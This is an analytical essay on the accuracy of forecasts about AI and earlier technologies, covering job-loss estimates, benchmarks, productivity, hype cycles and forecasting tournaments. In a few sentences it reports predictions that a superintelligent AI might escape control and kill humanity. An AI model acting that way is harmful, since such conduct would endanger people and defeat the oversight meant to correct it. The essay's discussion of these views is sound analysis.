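# Are AI's effects on society overstated or understated, and what limits them?

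## What does it mean to overstate or understate AI's effects?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do tasks that otherwise take human intelligence, such as translating, recognising faces or proving theorems. Computer scientists including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky introduced the name in 1955 in a research proposal that requested funding, and people have made grand forecasts about the field ever since, as Rehak (2025) recounts in *AI Narrative Breakdown*. Specialists' disagreement about those forecasts became a public debate when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

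Some people expect AI to bring abundance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2021 that progress "follows an exponential curve" and would soon bring a future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes these phrases as typical of a school of thought. Others expect AI to end humanity. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the writer Nate Soares believes that superintelligent AI, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, "will kill everyone". As quoted, neither prediction includes a year by which it could be proved false.

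Either kind of prediction can be hype, meaning a public claim that goes beyond the evidence available at the time. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) argues that apocalyptic ideas feed the hype and help the industry raise capital. They may, but a claim can be true even if it benefits the person making it.

### What a claim has to specify

People can judge whether a claim about AI's effects is too high or too low only after they settle exactly what is being claimed, by what date it should come true, which measure will be used to test it, and what the result will be compared with. For example, *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years.

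This claim is easier to check than most such claims because it gives a date (2030) and a measure (the unemployment rate). But the word "could" leaves it unclear whether 5 per cent unemployment in 2030 would refute Amodei. It is also unclear whether "half" means half of the jobs that existed in 2025 or half of those that would have existed in 2030 without AI. A high unemployment rate alone would not prove the warning right, since the US rate reached 10 per cent in October 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI.

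Whether AI has been overstated or understated can depend on which forecast it is compared with. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in 2025, in which AI takes over programming and then rapidly becomes superintelligent. It included numerical predictions so that it could be graded later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that real progress was roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. Progress was slower than that scenario predicted but faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the public, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with the best records in geopolitical prediction) had all expected too little.

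### Capability, adoption and effect

Capability is what an AI system can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Adoption happens when a person or organisation decides to use the system, and economists call the spread of adoption through an economy diffusion. An effect is a change in society, such as in output, jobs, health or politics, that would not have happened without AI. A forecast can be badly wrong about one of these and right about another, and one of the best-known forecasts about AI and work is an example.

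Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, and concluded that about 47 per cent of US employment was at risk. Lewis Silkin's summary, *The 702 jobs at risk of being replaced by robots* (2013), gives the time frame as "the next decade or two" and describes work that needs creative and social intelligence as safe.

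Frey and Osborne's forecast underestimated AI's capabilities. They rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as being at low risk of automation. A decade later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they noted that language models could write essays and code and had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10%, and they asked whether they had underestimated the near-term scope of automation. They still thought creative breakthroughs would stay with humans unless AI made major leaps. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

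As a forecast of AI's effects, the 47 per cent figure was too high, at least in the version most people heard. Frey and Osborne had written that 47 per cent of American jobs were "at risk". The press turned this into a claim that those jobs would be automated, as the newsletter *Late September long reads* recalls. The Washington think tank ITIF judged the two researchers against something like the press's version. Its *Oops the predicted 47 percent of job loss from AI didn’t happen* (2022) pointed to weak growth since 2013 in labour productivity, meaning output per hour of work.

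Productivity is a better test than unemployment. If machines had taken over nearly half of American work, output per hour should have risen sharply, but unemployment can stay low even as whole occupations vanish, provided that displaced workers find other jobs. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (May 2026) still found average economic growth and unemployment under 5 per cent. The "decade or two" does not end until 2033, but after thirteen years, nowhere near half of the jobs had gone.

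Later figures are easy to misread in the same way. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* cites a 2023 McKinsey estimate that AI could automate 60 to 70 per cent of the work people do, and a 2024 International Monetary Fund calculation that 40 per cent of the world's jobs are meaningfully exposed to AI. Both figures concern what machines might be able to do, not how employers will use them.

### How language models work, and how people measure them

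The current debate is mostly about large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Developers train it in two main stages.

Training starts with text prediction. Developers give the network a passage from a vast collection of books, articles and websites, and the network assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. A training program compares these probabilities with the word that actually followed, then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that word more probable. It repeats this over more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes, by Frey and Osborne's estimate. Developers don't give the network a dictionary, but it forms a system for representing the meanings of words as it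 gets better at prediction, according to a book extract in Fortune (2026). To produce an answer, the trained model predicts one word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates whole answers, each answer gets a score, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For chatbots, the scores have often come from people who say which of two answers they prefer. For some tasks, which researchers call verifiable, a computer can do the scoring by checking a formal proof or running tests on code. Training therefore pushes the model towards answers that people like or answers that pass the check, depending on where the scores come from.

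Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes one benchmark, FrontierMath, as "extremely challenging math problems with automatically verifiable answers". A model's score is the percentage of problems it solves. In August 2025 Todd forecast a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94 per cent by September. He also expected no large effects on economic output or employment by then, and he was right about that. A benchmark score is evidence only of a model's capability, not of its effects on society.

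The usual measure of economic effects is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP rises when a company builds a data centre in the country, whether or not the computers inside ever make anyone more productive, but it does not include the value of an hour that a parent saves on paperwork by using a free chatbot.

Total factor productivity (TFP) comes closer to what people mean when they say that a technology makes an economy more efficient. It is the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. Economists usually calculate its growth as a remainder:

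TFP growth = output growth − (α × capital growth) − ((1 − α) × labour growth)

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 4 per cent and labour by 1 per cent. Capital then accounts for about 1.3 percentage points of the growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves TFP growth of 1 per cent. Because TFP growth is the remainder, it also includes the effects of better management, good harvests and errors in the statistics, so a rise in TFP is not enough to establish that AI was the cause.

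### Transformationalists and sceptics

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, doubt that better data would end the argument. They group people by whether they expect AI to change society profoundly, not by whether they expect it to do good or harm. They call those who expect profound change transformationalists, and those who doubt that AI can or will bring it sceptics. Altman and Soares are both transformationalists, despite their differences. Temperament may separate the cheerful members of that camp from the gloomy ones. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who fears the worst, has attributed his own view to being "mildly depressed".

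Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1993 that it would be driven by accelerating technology, machines that improve themselves, and competition, because nobody would let a rival gain such a large advantage. The inventor Ray Kurzweil concedes that each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then leveling off. But he argues that each one builds on the last and grows faster, so the series as a whole is exponential, and he expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Weak transformationalists think the change is likely but not inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it depends on whether present trends continue and whether superintelligence is technically feasible. He expects both conditions to hold but doesn't consider either guaranteed.

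The labels work differently for sceptics. A weak sceptic makes long-range forecasts, as Kurzweil does, but lower ones. Theodore Modis, the leading example, expects S-curves rather than Kurzweil's exponentials. His forecasts can also be wrong. In 2005 he predicted that internet use would level off at about 72 per cent, and the American figure is now around 92. A strong sceptic thinks that nobody can usefully forecast technology that far ahead. Fisher and Severini give the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden as an example, and place the economist Daron Acemoglu close to her because he declined to estimate AI's effects beyond ten years. Someone can therefore be a strong sceptic without being sure that AI will change little.

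Fisher and Severini say that the camps are divided by three questions, and that science cannot prove the answer to any of them. The first is whether something that is not alive can be intelligent, and whether anyone would be able to recognise its intelligence. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn argued that intelligence may be inseparable from biology, while Bostrom stresses that transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons. The second is how far ahead it makes sense to predict. Kurzweil starts his curve at the Big Bang, which most economists would never do. The third is whether technological progress will speed up, hold steady or stall.

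Fisher and Severini approach that last question by comparing how fast innovations and bottlenecks multiply. A bottleneck is a step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. If innovations multiply faster than bottlenecks, each innovation makes the next easier and growth keeps accelerating. If the two keep pace, growth stays roughly steady, and if bottlenecks multiply faster, it stagnates. To support the pessimistic view, they cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

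A confident transformationalist has to answer all three questions in the right way, which Fisher and Severini consider a heavy burden. Their point is strongest for claims about the distant future. It is weaker for Amodei's warning, because anyone can check that against the unemployment rate in 2030 without a theory of non-biological intelligence.

### The argument that AI's limits rule out both extremes

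One can also argue against both utopian and apocalyptic predictions from what AI is and who makes it. Rehak gives the most complete version of this argument, and concludes that people should expect neither salvation by a benevolent AI nor extinction by an uncontrollable one. On this view, AI systems are tools with no intentions of their own. People set their goals, and operators modify them when they fail to serve their purpose. They also depend on human knowledge. A language model recombines what people have already written, so it should not be able to go far enough beyond that to cure every disease or outwit everyone. And the companies that build AI design it for their own purposes, which include neither giving abundance away nor destroying their customers, though stories about both may help their business. This view still leaves large but familiar effects, such as changes in the labour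 market, surveillance, fraud and more power for a few firms.

Economists stress two further constraints that could hold back AI's effects even if AI systems had no such limits. One is slow adoption. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found it "hard to imagine" rules that would let a computer turn left across oncoming traffic. *The Future of Employment* quotes this passage because Google had built driverless cars within the decade. Yet ten years after publishing that paper, Frey and Osborne found self-driving vehicles at work mainly in harbours, mines and warehouses, where engineers could arrange the surroundings to suit the machine. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor therefore put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

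The other constraint is bottlenecks, the steps that AI doesn't speed up, which can limit a single firm as well as a whole economy. If writing code takes 40 per cent of the time needed to release a program, and design, review and testing take the rest, then an AI that writes the code instantly shortens the job by only 40 per cent. Many of the lower forecasts of economic growth from AI use the same arithmetic. Bottlenecks may already be limiting programmers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, reported by Ars Technica in October 2026, which found that coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because the time they saved went into human review.

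## What happened to earlier technologies that were expected to change everything?

Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, and treat earlier technologies as a guide to it. Enthusiasts overestimated those technologies and doubters underestimated them, for different reasons.

In August 1858 engineers completed the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. News that had taken about ten days by ship could now cross in hours. Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick wrote that year in *The Story of the Telegraph* that it was "impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist". The cable failed within weeks, but a lasting one opened in 1866, and merchants in Liverpool and New York could follow each other's prices day by day. But the telegraph did not bring peace. Both sides in the American Civil War used it to direct their armies, and in 1870 Otto von Bismarck,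 Prussia's chief minister, published a shortened telegram that helped provoke France into declaring war. Briggs and Maverick were right about the technology, but they wrongly assumed that nations fight because they misunderstand one another.

The most quoted overstatement is about nuclear power. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in 1954 that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Defenders of the industry have argued that he meant fusion, which joins light atoms, not fission, which splits heavy ones and powers every commercial reactor. The Commission's fusion programme was still secret, so he could not have mentioned the programme.

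In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the historian Thomas Wellock finds little to support this defence. Strauss's papers contain no sign that he had fusion in mind, and his staff's suggestions for the speech dealt with reactors. A few days after the speech, reporters on a radio programme asked him about power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors, and he replied that the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

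Cost kept Strauss's prediction from coming true, as people in the electricity business warned at the time. Fuel was a small part of a customer's bill. Most of the rest paid for power stations, wires and staff, so even free uranium would not have made electricity free. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating, a utility, called Strauss's phrase "a myth". Reactors then proved expensive to build. The two that Georgia Power and its partners finished in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion, over twice the first estimate. Nuclear power supplies about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, which is a large effect by most standards but far smaller than the one Strauss described.

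Supersonic airliners failed in a different way. Engineers could build them, as nearly everyone had expected, but few airlines bought them. In the 1960s Boeing expected them to take over long-distance travel, and designed the 747 so that airlines could convert it into a freighter once passengers switched. The Anglo-French Concorde carried its first paying passengers in 1976 and its last in 2003, and only British Airways and Air France ever bought it. Aircraft flying faster than sound create a shock wave heard on the ground as a boom. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and such restrictions confined Concorde to ocean routes. Because high speed creates a lot of drag, Concorde burned roughly as much fuel as a 747 to cross the Atlantic, with about a quarter of the passengers, and too few people would pay the fares.

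The economist Paul Krugman underestimated the internet's growth in 1998. He predicted that it would soon slow, since most people have "nothing to say to each other", and that by about 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would look "no greater than the fax machine's". Demand kept growing because people found far more to do online than write to each other. Krugman has admitted that error, but 25 years after the prediction he defended the part about the economy. He wrote that information technology had brought a modest rise in productivity growth from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, and that the statistics showed no great boom over 25-year periods. He granted that GDP leaves out the pleasure of free videos, but said it had also left out the benefits of sanitation and cleaner air.

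This is a good reply to people who said the internet would transform the economy more than any earlier technology, but it is a poor defence of Krugman's prediction, which compared the internet with the fax machine. He asked whether broadband had made more difference than the washing machine, which is a much higher standard.

### When investors lose and the technology wins

Investors in the internet lost heavily even though the internet succeeded. The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index that includes many technology companies, fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't return to its peak until 2015. Similarly, British railway shares lost more than half their value in the five years after 1845, while the length of the country's railways more than doubled.

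A shareholder profits only if the company keeps some of the value it creates and the shares cost less than that amount. Suppose investors price a railway's shares expecting it to earn £10 million a year. A rival then builds a parallel line, fares fall, and the railway earns only £3 million. Its shares might drop by 70 per cent even though passengers benefit from the lower fares.

According to Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (where GPT means a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy), some economists had warned before the crash that the internet's effects would be slow to arrive, because firms had taken decades to reorganise around steam and electricity. The internet did eventually have big effects, but much later than enthusiasts had predicted. A company that has borrowed to build for expected customers can go bankrupt before they arrive. In 2026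 Krugman compared the AI boom with the telecommunications boom of the 1990s. If that comparison holds, a crash in AI shares would hurt shareholders but would be weak evidence about AI's effects on everyone else.

### What happens when someone scores every forecast

Anyone can choose cases like these to suit an argument. Muehlhauser (2019) complained in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that believers in long-range forecasting list a few predictions that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly. A fairer method is to score every forecast in a document.

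In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What were they thinking?". About 45 per cent received an average grade of at least "Okay", the second-highest grade. The experts gave their best grades to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives ranked near the bottom.

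Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concluded that they probably did expect that many to come true. He pointed to a second, shorter list of "less likely" innovations, which they treated as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have put the 100 innovations on the main list above 83, which would make them far too confident.

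In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened near the predicted year, with an allowed error of 30 per cent of the time the forecaster had looked ahead. For example, an invention predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to appear between 1997 and 2003. About 38 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years met this test, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did.

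Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later applied the same rule to 16 older documents that looked at least ten years ahead. In Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, 47 of 128 technology forecasts succeeded, or 37 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in the earlier study. The choice of documents probably explains much of the gap, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often technology forecasts come true. Two-thirds of the forecasts in one NASA report on space succeeded, compared with about one in six in a 1964 survey of experts by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

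The highest accuracy score comes from the study with the most lenient grading rule. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. A technology counted if it existed anywhere in the world as a fully tested system, a product on sale or an experiment in the field, even if no army depended on it. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because armies often put off buying a weapon until they need it. They did not count technologies that nobody had forecast, though they consider such omissions as serious as false predictions.

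These researchers found that forecasts about computing did better than others. Albright's judges passed about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication, and less than about half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information, and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and armour. Fye and colleagues also found better results for computers and robots, but could not explain why from their data. Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could follow the trend. Mullins's results offer some support, since forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for those that relied on expert opinion.

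This is mildly encouraging for anyone forecasting what AI will be able to do, provided that the trend continues and is the right one to follow. Early in the twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling. He extended the pattern to technology and thought in general, and predicted that by 2025 or sooner progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity", as Fisher and Severini recount.

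Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from that period with what happened, and found that predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were on the way to coming true, and technical experts did little better than anyone else. Briggs and Maverick's mistake about the telegraph was therefore a common one, and someone who forecasts AI's benchmark scores well may still be unable to forecast its effect on jobs or wars.

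### Amara's law and the hype cycle

People who discuss hype often cite a rule by Roy Amara of the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation. The rule, as *The Perils of Prediction* puts it, is that people overestimate short-term changes and underestimate long-term ones. A new technology cannot at first live up to the press coverage and speculation it attracts, and by the time it becomes powerful, people have stopped paying attention.

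If the rule applied to dates, near-term forecasts would name dates that were too early and long-term forecasts would name dates that were too late. Fye and colleagues found no overall tendency either way, and Mullins found none in forecasts of ten years or more. *Futurism's Track Record* suggests that futurists are often too optimistic about dates, but it relies on wide reading rather than a count. Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead and mostly expected too much. The economist John Kay notes that no artificial moons light our cities and that nobody lives in undersea colonies. He thinks electronics was the only large area where extending the trends of 1966 would have underestimated progress.

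None of this quite refutes Amara, because his law is about effects, while Fye and Mullins mostly scored predictions of events and their dates. The law is also hard to test, because he didn't specify when the short run ends. It fits the internet well, since investors expected too much of it by 2000 and Krugman expected too little of it by 2005. But the 1960s forecasts for supersonic flight were too high for 1980 and even further off by 2003. A failed technology has no long-run effects for forecasters to underestimate, so people who illustrate the law naturally choose technologies that succeeded.

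Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, has published a chart of a similar idea, called the "hype cycle", since 1995. Expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb gently to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by judgement. They draw a new chart every year, so other people can check whether technologies move along the curve.

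Most technologies don't complete Gartner's hype cycle, in which high expectations are followed by a trough of disappointment and then recovery. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts from 2000 onwards and found that only a handful of more than 200 technologies had followed the expected path from year to year, while over 50 had appeared only once. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. These counts are rough, since an entry can also disappear because Gartner has renamed it or merged it with another, but they are evidence against the idea that disappointment is a stage on the way to success. AI did recover from several slumps, known as AI winters, and people still talk about those slumps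 partly because it recovered.

### Which failures and successes people remember

Judging sceptics only by what they wrote about electricity, cars and the internet makes them seem always wrong, because it leaves out products such as personal jetpacks, whose critics were forgotten along with the product. Collections of absurd predictions have the opposite bias, since accurate forecasts are rarely amusing enough to repeat. Muehlhauser mentions a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, but hardly anybody has heard of the forecast. It is just as easy to overlook innovations such as the shipping container, which cut the cost of world trade but caused little of the excitement that surrounded nuclear power.

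Quoting only part of a speech can produce the same bias. Strauss is notorious for "too cheap to meter", the worst forecast in a passage that also predicted an end to great famines, faster and safer travel, and longer lives. The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, argued that much of this had come true by 2018. Strauss was right about travel and lifespans, but that assessment is generous about famine, as tens of millions of people starved in China a few years after he spoke.

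To avoid choosing forecasters by their results, the software engineer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Those whose predictions he could score did terribly. Patrick Dixon was right 10 per cent of the time and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent. Luu had to add accurate forecasters from memory for comparison, which he admits may have biased his sample. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, asked a research group to score the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought hard about technology but had not become famous just for being right. He concluded that they had done about as well as one might expect of thoughtful people trying something difficult.

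So two people who both chose their samples carefully formed very different impressions. The results depend as much on the grading as on the choice of forecasters. Ray Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86 per cent accuracy, but Luu checked the list of predictions behind that claim and scored it at 7 per cent.

### Does AI belong with any earlier technology?

Most of the forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list were about particular inventions, so its 45 per cent success rate does not mean that Sam Altman has a 45 per cent chance of being right about abundance. Very few people have ever made a scorable claim that one technology would transform everything. Estimating a probability for AI from the past first requires choosing a reference class, meaning a group of earlier cases that AI is supposed to resemble.

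Forecasts of AI's effects can depend on which earlier technologies it is compared with. If AI is like electricity, engines and computers, it should matter a great deal without making the economy grow much faster. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that average US income has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through all of those inventions. If AI is like the technologies on Gartner's hype cycle charts, it will probably disappoint. But if it is like the Industrial Revolution, which raised the growth rate itself, the steady 2 per cent is no guide. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups still disagree widely, even when they have an incentive to agree, because of what they believed before they considered AI.

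Some transformationalists reply that AI can't be grouped with earlier technologies. Electricity gave inventors more power to work with, but people still had to do the inventing. An AI that can do research could speed up the invention of everything else, including better AI. Karnofsky says in his newsletter, *Cold Takes*, that predictions of transformative AI probably have a better chance of coming true than the ones Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein made. He adds that even if the chances are only equal, people should take the AI predictions much more seriously. That may justify preparing for such an AI, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

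Krugman (2026) grants in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* that it is "somewhat odd" to look to history for the effects of a radical innovation, since by definition nothing like it has happened before. But this was also true of the telegraph, and Briggs and Maverick thought so too. If AI is unlike anything before it, the record of earlier technologies is weaker evidence that its effects will be modest. Transformationalists would still need separate evidence that its effects will be enormous, based on what AI systems can do and what else holds back research.

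Earlier technologies are a better guide to narrower questions. We can learn a lot from the railways about whether AI companies can lose fortunes while their customers benefit. Concorde is a warning against assuming that people will adopt whatever engineers can build. But we can't use the track record of old forecasts to work out how fast an economy grows when machines do much of the research, because no such machines existed until recently.

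## How accurate have predictions about AI been?

For several decades, the best-known predictions about AI gave dates that were much too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic, predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". They expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem in the same period. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he said the magazine had misquoted him.

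Simon and Newell's predictions about chess and theorems came true, but took nearly four times as long as the two men expected. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

Early programs had handled small problems, where a computer could try most of the possibilities. But the possibilities multiply with every step. If a chess player has 30 legal moves each turn, there are 900 ways to play the next two moves and about 590 trillion ways to play the next ten. The mathematician James Lighthill made this "combinatorial explosion" a central criticism in his 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, and found that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". Britain then stopped funding AI research at all but a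 few universities. The American government had already cut most of its funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966. The Defense Department's research agency cut its spending on AI in the mid-1970s.

These cuts brought on the first AI winter. Another began in the late 1980s, after companies had spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases the rules didn't cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987.

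People kept making grand predictions after both AI winters. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website, lists Vinge's 1993 prediction that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023. The site collects failed predictions, so it doesn't show how often such predictions fail.

### When forecasters began to expect too little

Two surveys by the researcher Katja Grace suggest that errors in AI predictions changed direction between 2016 and 2022. In 2016 she asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the answers in 2023 and found no overall tendency to predict milestones too early or too late. Six milestones had arrived sooner than the median answer, and six had arrived later or were overdue. The researchers had correctly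 predicted 2023 for the history essay.

Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, mostly with different researchers. When Alexander wrote in 2023, nine of the 32 milestones had already arrived, all sooner than the median answer. None could have been late yet, because the earliest median date was 2024. However, the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving so early. If they had judged their own uncertainty well, only about three of the 32 would have arrived that early.

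Some of the nine had already happened before the survey. The program Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected that to happen in 2027. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem and give the same number whenever someone asks. The typical predicted date moved back by three years between the two surveys, which were six years apart.

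Predictions of human-level AI are even less reliable. In 2016, Grace asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked about every occupation instead, the median answer was 2138.

Forecasters also underestimated scores on benchmarks. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7 per cent by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The actual score was about 50 per cent. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters' predictions were too low by the widest margin, and were still too low in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' predictions had improved. Steinhardt's own forecasts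 for 2023 held up well. He had given slightly better than even odds that the MATH score would be higher than it turned out to be.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants worked in teams but refined their own forecasts over four stages (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

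By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the following probabilities to what AI achieved on three benchmarks:

- 9.3 per cent for MATH
- 7.2 per cent for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects
- 20.1 per cent for QuALITY, a test of reading long passages

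Specialists had given probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent. AI systems then reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and specialists 8.6 per cent.

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the four had been certain to happen together or not at all, the chance could have been as high as 2.3 per cent.

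Superforecasters and specialists were both too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. They expected clean hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen.

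The institute also found almost no relationship between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so the results don't show whose beliefs about that risk are more likely to be right.

### Scoring the forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did much better on 2025. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter about AI and its posts on X. They were an unusual group. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that the result would be as bad as human extinction.

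The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The forecast for RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, was also nearly exact. Forecasts were too high for a set of real programming problems (88 per cent against an actual 80.9) but too low for simple computer tasks (60 against 72.6) and cybersecurity competitions (62 against 82).

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2 to 24 per cent. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that 24 per cent was already above the median forecast for a year later among people who answered before the announcement.

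The survey's forecasts about the world outside the laboratory were too low for AI companies' revenue and too high for public concern about technology. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.) Respondents expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

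*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a series of regular surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute began in mid-2025. The panel has mostly been too cautious about capability. In late 2025 its median expert expected AI to solve 14 per cent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The sample was small, though. One reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved 3 between them.

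Todd, who is himself on the panel, compared its forecasts and others with what had happened by October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
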